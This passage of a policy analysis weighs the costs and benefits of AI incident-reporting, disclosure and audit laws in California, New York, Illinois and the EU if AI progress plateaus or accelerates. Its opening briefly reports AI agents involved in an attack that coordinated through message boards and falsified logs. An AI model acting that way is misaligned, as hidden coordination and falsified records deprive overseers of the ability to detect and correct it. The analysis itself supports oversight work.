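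Companies can choose the limits of voluntary disclosure. METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well it had investigated the attack. They could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Some important facts also emerged slowly. Fortune (2026) reports that at a security conference in August, OpenAI staff described how the agents had collaborated through message boards. The findings about falsified logs followed later that month. The EU code requires regular updates and a final root-cause analysis, so a regulator does not have to depend on what a company decides to investigate.

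OpenAI's prompt announcement in July is also weaker evidence for voluntary disclosure than it looks, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack. The German incident became public more than three months after it happened, and only because reporters connected it to OpenAI. It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the incident, but a mandatory report could have established that.

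## What the measures are worth if progress plateaus

Incidents like those of 2026 could still happen after a plateau, because companies and their customers would still be using the models that caused them. A plateau would change the value of most disclosure and reporting duties other than incident reporting. This assessment covers only duties to disclose and report, not Europe's rules on safeguards and outside testing.

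### What companies would still have to file

If AI abilities stopped growing, companies would probably still release cheaper and faster models, or versions adapted to law or medicine, and some of these would need a transparency report. But a report is quick to write when the model can do nothing new, and a company that releases no models doesn't have to write one.

Duties due on a fixed schedule would continue during a plateau year. The table estimates what they would cost ten large developers under the two state laws in one such year, using the earlier figures of $200 an hour and 40 hours for each quarterly summary. The other figures are invented.

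| Item | Assumption | Cost in a plateau year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | 8 per company across both states | $640,000 |
| Yearly framework review | 100 hours per company | $200,000 |
| Transparency reports | 2 per company, 50 added hours each | $200,000 |
| Incident reports | 2 per company, 30 hours each | $120,000 |
| State offices | $2 million in each state | $4 million |
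| Total | | $5.16 million |

The companies' work comes to $1.16 million, about a fifth of what ten developers would spend at the cautious estimate of $560,000 each. The two state offices account for more than three quarters of the total, so if neither state reduced its staff, most of the money would pay people to read documents that contained little new information.

### Decisions the reports could still improve

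If progress plateaus, incident reports are the measure most likely to stay useful. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI to follow earlier general-purpose technologies, whose effects depended more on how fast people adopted them than on what they could do. On that view, AI use could keep spreading long after the best models stopped improving, and the models' faults would spread with it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay with people who expect rapid progress, and even those people would not be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The same unreliability would matter much more in a hospital than in booking travel.

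The number of incidents is roughly the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. If use grows by 50% a year and the failure rate stays the same, incidents increase fivefold in four years. To keep the number constant, developers and users would have to cut the failure rate by a third every year. Incident reports could help by revealing recurring causes, such as test environments with an unintended route to the internet. A fix would also be worth more if the model stayed in service for years.

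If progress plateaus, much of the harm would probably come from small errors in ordinary use, and California's definition of a reportable incident would miss many of them. If a model recommended the wrong dose and a patient was hurt, the developer would not have to report it unless somebody had lost control of the model. The European definition fits a plateau better because it includes serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure.

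Governments would also need to know whether the plateau was real. A company that stops releasing better models may have run out of ways to improve them or may be keeping the best ones for its own staff. Governments can't tell which from transparency reports, because a company doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only internally. The quarterly summaries might show the difference, although the law requires them to cover risk assessments rather than capability itself. Test scores can also mislead, since a model that already answers 98% of the questions correctly has almost no room to score higher.

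A more useful figure would be how much computing power developers use to automate AI development. In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Newsom proposed requiring developers to disclose it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If that amount kept rising while the models got no better, it would be fairly strong evidence of a plateau.

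A government convinced that progress had stalled could relax its rules. Repealing the two American laws would save at most what they cost, about $5 million a year in the example. Relaxing Europe's rules could save more. Suppose ten companies each spend €10 million a year on safeguards and outside evaluation, and half of that spending becomes unnecessary. If the reports made officials confident enough to relax the rules two years earlier, the companies would save €100 million in total.

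For now, California is moving toward stricter rules. The panel wants the state to expand incident reporting and require independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It was responding to dozens of incidents, so its advice is weak evidence of what legislators would do during a plateau. But a plateau would produce no alarming event to force legislators to act, so unnecessary rules could easily survive for years.

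If progress plateaus, opponents can fairly object that developers are paying to document risks that no longer grow. Reason Foundation's complaint about quarterly summaries would then apply to almost every filing. If a March summary reports that a model could help an amateur with one step in making a pathogen, repeating this in June is unlikely to change anyone's mind, even if the risk is serious.

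However, the risk from a model can grow even if the model stays the same. People may find new ways around its safeguards or connect it to more sensitive systems. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, gives the example of Claude Code, which made Anthropic's model a far more capable programmer by giving it access to tools, without extra training. This is a reason to check the risk periodically, but hardly every three months.

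### How a fixed threshold drifts

A plateau could last for many years, and the laws might gradually come to cover the wrong companies, because a compute threshold written into law stays fixed while computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

As computing gets cheaper, more models will cross the threshold. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $139 million. If the price of compute halved every two years, the same run would cost $35 million after four years and $4.3 million after ten. Many more organisations could then afford to train models above the threshold, including models that nobody considered advanced. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 will rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. During a plateau, companies would have less reason to pay for enormous training runs, so the number might grow more slowly.

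The $500 million revenue test limits this effect in the United States. A start-up that trained such a model in 2036 would still have only the lighter duties. If those duties cost $60,000, as estimated earlier, they would equal 1.4% of the cost of the training run, compared with 0.04% today.

The revenue test does not exempt a large company from another industry. Curl (2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open model Qwen, in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*. If Airbnb fine-tuned a sufficiently large version of Qwen, and California also counted the compute used in the original training, Airbnb could technically become a frontier developer. Europe has no revenue test, and Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably reached its threshold of 10^25 operations.

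Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because equally capable models fall below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If that factor is g, then after t years:

compute needed = compute needed today ÷ g^t

If g is 3, developers could match a model that needs 10^27 operations today with less than 10^26 operations in just over two years, and with less than 10^25 in just over four. If g is 60, they would reach those levels in about seven and fourteen months. The higher rate seems unlikely to last long, but even one year of it would make the American threshold a poor guide.

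A company can get a similar effect by distilling its own models. Epoch AI describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's abilities and used 3% of the compute. At that ratio, a distilled copy of the 10^27 model would need 3 × 10^25 operations, which falls below the American threshold but not the European one. Curl suggests that California may have to count the compute used to train the original model too.

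The two kinds of drift need opposite corrections. Raising the threshold would exclude cheap, unremarkable models but also exempt more of the efficient, capable ones. Lowering it would do the reverse.

The pace of AI progress determines which developers fall below the compute threshold. During a plateau, smaller developers catch up with the leaders, so models of nearly equal ability fall on both sides of it. If progress accelerates and the leaders' training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the leaders remain covered, but others may stay below the threshold while matching the dangerous abilities the leaders' models had a year earlier. *The Closing Window* warns that regulation by compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

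California's compute total includes reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, but not the compute a model uses while it runs, according to the text published by AGORA. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European threshold doesn't cover this compute either. It suggests that an ability that would otherwise require 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model used more compute while answering.

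Epoch AI illustrates the effect with GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original training compute. Together with more computation per answer, it raised the score on a difficult science test from 48% to 77%. A company could therefore keep improving its products without training a much larger model. If it did not consider the changes a substantial modification, it would publish no new transparency report, and outsiders might mistake continued progress for a plateau.

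### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies, which would avoid many of these problems. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A drug usually becomes no riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. The danger from an AI developer likewise depends partly on its security, its staff and how its models interact.

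Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators can count training compute consistently. It is unclear whether the count should include failed training runs or the compute other models use to generate training text. If a model keeps learning after its release, it is hard to say when training ends. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently and so disagree about whether a model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect officials to find it easier to track companies and their spending, which change more slowly than models.

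Another advantage is that the law would no longer need to define what counts as a new model. Developers would report important new capabilities at regular intervals and, in between, any major decision likely to increase capability or risk substantially. A company could not avoid reporting by improving a product in many small steps. During a plateau, though, this approach would be more burdensome than California's, because reports would be due on a schedule rather than when a developer releases a model.

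The spending test could also release companies from the law without a vote in the legislature. If a developer with $3 billion in revenue cut its AI research budget from $1.5 billion to $800 million because larger models were no longer worth the investment, it would soon fall outside the law. It could then stop writing repetitive summaries, but it would also stop reporting incidents, even if millions of people still used its models. A legislature could solve this by basing the requirement for frameworks and risk summaries on research spending, and the requirement for incident reports on revenue or the number of users.

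Companies might try to evade a spending test by splitting research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to treat related firms as one, and SB 53 does this when it counts revenue. Their reply is weaker to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to many smaller developers. They concede that regulating the largest companies might then be inadequate, but think it would still be necessary. A plateau strengthens this objection because it gives smaller developers time to catch up.

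### California's review of its definitions

The California Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on SB 53's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. The department considered public comments submitted before 1 June 2026 to prepare them, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists due dates up to 2039 and gives no end date. As of August 2026, it listed no report as filed.

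Only the Legislature can change the definitions, as Future of Privacy Forum explains, so a yearly recommendation helps only if legislators act on it. Curl writes as if the department could change them itself. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft California Report, had already warned that algorithmic efficiency and distillation could make compute thresholds obsolete.

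The department must favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training or deployment whether the law will apply. Training compute meets these criteria well. GovAI's *Training Compute Thresholds* calls it the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, partly because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. Tests of dangerous abilities meet the criteria less well because a company learns the results only after at least some training. A company usually knows its research budget in advance, but outsiders may have trouble checking that budget if the company is private.

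The department must also follow any definition in federal law as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, with its test of $1 billion in AI spending over three years, California might move closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach.

A plateau would create a problem that the review may not solve. The law requires the department to keep the definitions focused on models and developers "at the frontier", but if the frontier stopped moving, dozens of developers could reach it. The department could recommend a higher threshold, but that would exempt some companies whose models are as capable as those still covered. If it kept the old threshold, the law would cover many of the smaller companies that legislators wanted to spare. The Legislature anticipated part of this problem, writing in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic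 risks and that new legislation may then be needed.

### Which duties pass

Transparency reports are easily worth their cost, since each adds only about $10,000 of work in the example. Customers might also get more use from a report if the model it covers stays in service for five years rather than six months.

Incident reporting is worth having during a plateau if it covers failures in ordinary use and the lessons reach other companies. In the example, reporting costs developers $120,000 a year, and adding half the budget of the two state offices brings the total to $2.12 million a year. To cover that cost, the reports would have to prevent a $20 million accident about once every nine years. Reports under the European definition could plausibly do that. California's law may capture too few incidents, and it does not require Cal OES to warn other developers.

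The quarterly summaries stop being worth their cost once a plateau is well established. They may help to confirm the plateau in its first year or two, but after that another set would rarely change a decision. Switching to one summary a year for each state would cut the cost from $640,000 to $160,000. Both laws already allow a different schedule, so neither state would have to amend its law.

The yearly framework review takes little work and is probably worth keeping if it makes a company consider how new tools have changed the risk. The ban on false statements and the whistleblower protections are also worth having, because they require little of an honest company when nobody has a concern to report.

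Under the values assumed earlier, the two American laws together aren't worth their cost, since they provide information worth $2 million a year for $5.16 million. They would roughly break even if the summaries were yearly and the state offices were a third of the assumed size. New York's taxpayers would have little reason to demand a smaller office, because developers pay for the office.

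## What the measures are worth if progress accelerates

If progress speeds up, developers will have more to report and governments will face more decisions. Ball (2026) describes two extremes in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. In the cautious case, automated research brings noticeably better models every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the other, it produces what he would call superintelligence within a few months to a couple of years. He expects an outcome in between.

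It is not yet clear how far automation is driving AI progress. In August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, found empirical evidence that developers are automating their research, but limited evidence that this makes models improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up. IFP adds that even full automation might only sustain the present trend, but that trend is already fast enough to count as acceleration here.

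### What a fast year would cost

The table shows the earlier estimate for ten large developers under the two American laws beside one for a year of rapid progress. The second estimate uses the same hours and rates but assumes that each company releases a model every month, revises its framework four times and reports 20 incidents, and that each state triples its office's budget.

| Item | Plateau year (illustrative) | Fast year (illustrative) |
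|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | $640,000 | $640,000 |
| Framework reviews and revisions | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Transparency reports | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| Incident reports | $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| State offices | $4 million | $12 million |
| Total | $5.16 million | $15.84 million |

The cost triples, but the possible benefit grows far more. In the earlier example, a better decision under acceleration was worth $50 billion, and the laws could account for only a fifth of that because companies would probably have published most of the information anyway. The laws therefore pay for themselves if the information has at least a 0.16% chance of changing such a decision in a given year. With the 1% chance assumed earlier, their expected benefit is $100 million a year, about six times their cost.

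The two laws therefore pass this half of the test fairly easily, unless the information arrives too late to use.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

One common measure of AI ability is the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length keeps doubling at a steady rate, then over any delay it grows by:

growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

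IFP cites a doubling time of roughly seven months for software engineering. The table also shows doubling times of four months and, if AI research speeds itself up, two months.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York incident report) | 1% | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 15 days (California incident report) | 5% | 9% | 19% |
| 3 months (internal-use summary) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
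| 6 months (European Model Report update) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 year (framework review) | 3.3 times | 8 times | 64 times |

An incident report is still nearly current when it arrives, even in California, but a quarterly summary is not. New York's summary for January to March is due on 30 April. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it will have doubled between 1 January and that date. California's yearly summary of incidents could describe an event from when AI could complete tasks only an eighth as long.

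These figures measure how old the information is, not how much risk has grown, because a task eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. Some documents stay useful longer than others. If a framework requires extra security once a model can design a pathogen, the rule works however soon a model reaches that level, but a risk assessment of a particular model loses its value when a better model replaces it.

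The reporting deadline also matters less if the response is slow. Suppose California receives a report after 15 days, studies it for 30 and changes a rule 180 days later. Task length would grow 3.6 times over those 225 days. With a 72-hour deadline, it would still grow 3.4 times. But suppose the state warned other developers at once, and they checked their own systems in nine days, as Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack. The shorter deadline would then halve the total time from 24 days to 12.

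California's expert panel proposes a 48-hour deadline for reporting incidents, CalMatters reports. That is 13 days shorter than the state's current deadline but only one day shorter than New York's, and it would give staff less time to find out what happened. A duty to pass warnings on to other companies would probably do more good than cutting the deadline from 72 hours to 48.

### What regulators would see of AI-driven research

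AI-driven research would appear first inside the companies, possibly months before any customer noticed. IFP worries that the gap between internal and public models could widen, which would concentrate power in the leading company. The current laws do little to reveal such a gap.

Suppose a company starts using a powerful new model for its own research on 5 January 2027 and offers it to nobody else. Cal OES might receive a summary of the risks in late March or early April. DFS would receive one by 30 April, 115 days after the company started using the model. In Europe, the AI Office might hear nothing until the company released another model or updated an existing Model Report, which could take six months. The public might learn nothing unless the company changed its framework because of the new model, in which case the public would learn of the change within 30 days.

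The two state offices might not learn much from the summaries either, because the laws require no disclosures specific to automated research, as IFP points out. A company could truthfully report that it considered the risk low without mentioning that its model now designed half the company's experiments. The European report is better on this point because companies must describe in it how they plan to use AI in further development.

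IFP lists figures that would tell outsiders more:

- how many people still work on research and development
- how often they review or correct the AI's work
- how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones

It recommends that companies publish these figures voluntarily and that the law require only information about risk management. California's panel would make the figure on computing power compulsory.

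The panel is more convincing on this point. A company racing its competitors has a strong reason to stop volunteering the figures just when they matter most. If each monthly figure took ten hours to prepare, a year of them would cost a company $24,000, less than half the cost of the eight quarterly summaries. The state would need a careful definition, because otherwise a developer could label the same work as product testing.

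As IFP describes it, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require a developer to report an internal model that, "when unprompted", had shown it could materially accelerate or automate AI research. This duty looks close to ideal whether progress speeds up or stalls, because it would impose almost no burden if no model ever reached that level. But "materially" could cover models that already exist. OpenAI already claims that GPT-5.3-Codex helped to speed up its own development, so several companies might have to file as soon as the law took effect, and the reports would not then show when something new had begun.

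### Whether the offices could keep up

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's proposal that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department, evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI could keep up.

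Faster releases would make this harder. Suppose a team of five needs 20 working days to evaluate a model, and can therefore evaluate about 12 a year. If five laboratories each release a model every four months, they produce 15 a year, slightly more than one team can evaluate. If each releases one a month, they produce 60, requiring five teams, or 25 people. Reading a company's own report is much quicker than testing its model, but the workload for Cal OES and DFS would grow in the same proportion.

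IFP wants CAISI to have at least 184 staff and $84 million a year. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for an earlier version of SB 53. Its job is narrower, but eight people could not do much independent testing. DFS can grow more easily because developers pay its costs. The AI Office has the broadest job of the three.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments must start early because building this capacity takes years. Khan illustrates the delay with a law on reporting cyber incidents that Congress passed in 2022. Four years later, or twelve doublings at a doubling time of four months, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

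The offices also differ in what they could do with a warning. DFS could use its rule-making power to ask about automated research, but neither DFS nor Cal OES could halt it. The AI Office could act against a model on the European market, but perhaps not against one kept inside the company.

The November recommendations, which need the Legislature's approval, would give California much stronger powers. They include baseline safety standards and the authority to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control. The company could challenge the order in court only after it took effect, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns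 of dangerous AI models* reports.

If officials had the power to order a shutdown, good information would be far more valuable, because they could act on it within hours. But quarterly summaries of a company's own risk assessments would rarely provide compelling evidence of an imminent threat. Without faster reports or evaluators inside the company, officials would probably have to choose between acting on a rumour and doing nothing.

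### Too little, or the right start

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to slow that work, which no disclosure law makes possible. Under IFP's version of pacing, the government would identify the most dangerous kinds of automated research and set thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research or useful applications.

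Some forecasters who fear losing control of AI want far more disclosure. They want companies to publish almost all their research as it happens, including code and training runs, and keep secret only model weights, a significant share of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive material. Outside experts could then check each safety argument before officials relied on it, and companies would have less reason to race for secret algorithms. But rivals and covert projects could copy the published algorithms. The proposal also wouldn't be worth having if progress stalled, because it would destroy most of the industry's trade secrets even if the danger never came.

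Ganz and Koch make a narrower criticism in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. A developer that discovers a new risk has no duty to update its assessment, so employees who may lose their jobs are left to warn the public. Outside evaluators might be the first independent people to see a dangerous model, but late amendments removed their protection, and a non-disclosure agreement can keep them silent.

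Supporters of disclosure don't claim it is enough. Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute calls it a starting point. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) praised SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies could fill in as they established best practices. A year later, Singer and colleagues wrote that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Ball still opposed mandatory safety standards in early 2026 because he thought officials would probably design them badly and make safety worse.

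The main disagreement is about time. If dangerous capabilities emerge gradually, governments can collect evidence, learn from it and write better rules. In California, fifteen months passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect, long enough for task length to grow 13-fold if it doubles every four months. The response to the Hugging Face attack was quicker. Legislators could next introduce bills on 7 December, 140 days after OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, but at that rate task length would still have more than doubled in the meantime.

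A measure can be well worth having and still be far from sufficient. Suppose a company's internal research produces a dangerous capability. Disclosure prevents harm only if a warning reaches an official, the official understands it, somebody has the power to respond, and there is still time. If each step has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is about 6%. A 6% chance of preventing the harm could easily justify $15.84 million of paperwork, but it would leave the public unprotected 94% of the time. If better staff and stronger powers raised two of those chances to 90%, the overall chance would rise to about 20%, making the same report worth about three times as much.

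Critics are therefore right that disclosure is not enough, but that is no reason to repeal the laws. Limiting the pace of AI development would require the same information, since nobody can enforce a threshold without knowing when a company has crossed it.

### Laws and proposals on outside verification

Ball compares SB 53 to a law that makes Walmart publish its accounts but provides for no auditors. Investors trust company accounts largely because private auditors check them, and he wants similar bodies to verify AI developers' claims. His own AI-assisted estimate is that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue. At 0.1%, an audit would cost $500,000 for a developer with $500 million in revenue and $20 million for one with $20 billion. The smaller developer's paperwork costs about $116,000 in the plateau year above and $384,000 in the fast one. AI audits could cost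 more than 0.1% because auditors would first have to develop standard methods, which accountants already have.

Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the 18 months between the signing and the start of the audits, task length would grow about 22 times at a four-month doubling time. Large developers must also send Illinois a further set of internal-use summaries and report incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

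Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes these as compliance audits. An auditor could find out whether staff ran the tests the company had promised, which outsiders usually can't. But a developer with a vague framework could pass without being safe. Khan similarly objects that the audits in OpenAI's proposal would not check whether a public report was complete or its redactions were justified. The Illinois law does at least set rules for auditors' access and for publishing results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

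California has started with rules for auditors. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for independent verifiers from 1 January 2027, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of auditors, according to CIO Dive. The California State Senate describes SB 813's framework as voluntary, and neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor. The on-site verifiers that Newsom asked his experts to consider would conduct regular audits, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

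On-site verifiers would suit faster progress much better than a yearly audit, because they could notice a change within days. Four verifiers at $250,000 each would cost a company $1 million a year. But they would still depend on the company for their income, and Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors already felt "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The expert panel suggests that the state could assign evaluations itself and revoke the licences of auditors who lose their independence. It also suggests a surcharge on audit fees to fund public computing, but the surcharge would make thorough audits more expensive.

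The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary checks. By June 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release, CSIS reports. Officials could get results from those evaluations sooner than from any state filing, though companies can withdraw from the agreements. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally enforceable, but the audits in the FRONTIER Act would be if Congress passed it.

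The table applies the plateau half of the test to these additions. The costs are rough and use Ball's ratio for yearly audits.

| Addition | What it verifies | Added cost to a developer | Still worth paying for on a plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Compliance with the law | About $500,000 at the smallest large developer, up to $20 million at one with $20 billion in revenue | Probably for the first audit or two, then only every few years |
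| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The auditors' competence and independence | None unless it hires an auditor | Yes, if the auditors also examine everyday uses of AI |
| Verifiers on site (under consideration) | Daily practice, including internal use | About $1 million | No, once a plateau is clear |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yearly compliance, with continuous assessment at the largest companies | A yearly audit, plus the assessor's fees at the largest | The first audits, but not continuous assessment |
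| White House accord | Whatever the outside auditor agrees to examine | Mainly the auditor's fee | Only if customers or insurers trust the result |

If ten developers each paid the minimum of $500,000 a year for an Illinois audit, the $5 million total would nearly double the cost of the two older state laws during a plateau. The first audit might still be worth it, because a government could relax its other rules if it had trustworthy evidence that companies keep their promises. It would learn nothing new from a fifth audit if the companies' practices hadn't changed.

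The Californian laws do better because the auditors can do other work. CalMatters reports that the panel's members expect a system of trained auditors for catastrophic risk to make other harms easier to evaluate. If AI progress stalled, those harms would be much of the remaining work.

A legislature could also let the frequency of audits depend on the evidence. For example, it could require an audit every three years, and place verifiers on site if the computing power a company used to automate its research doubled within six months. A company whose research had stalled would pay about $170,000 a year for an audit at the minimum price, and would pay for on-site verifiers only if its own figures showed such a doubling.
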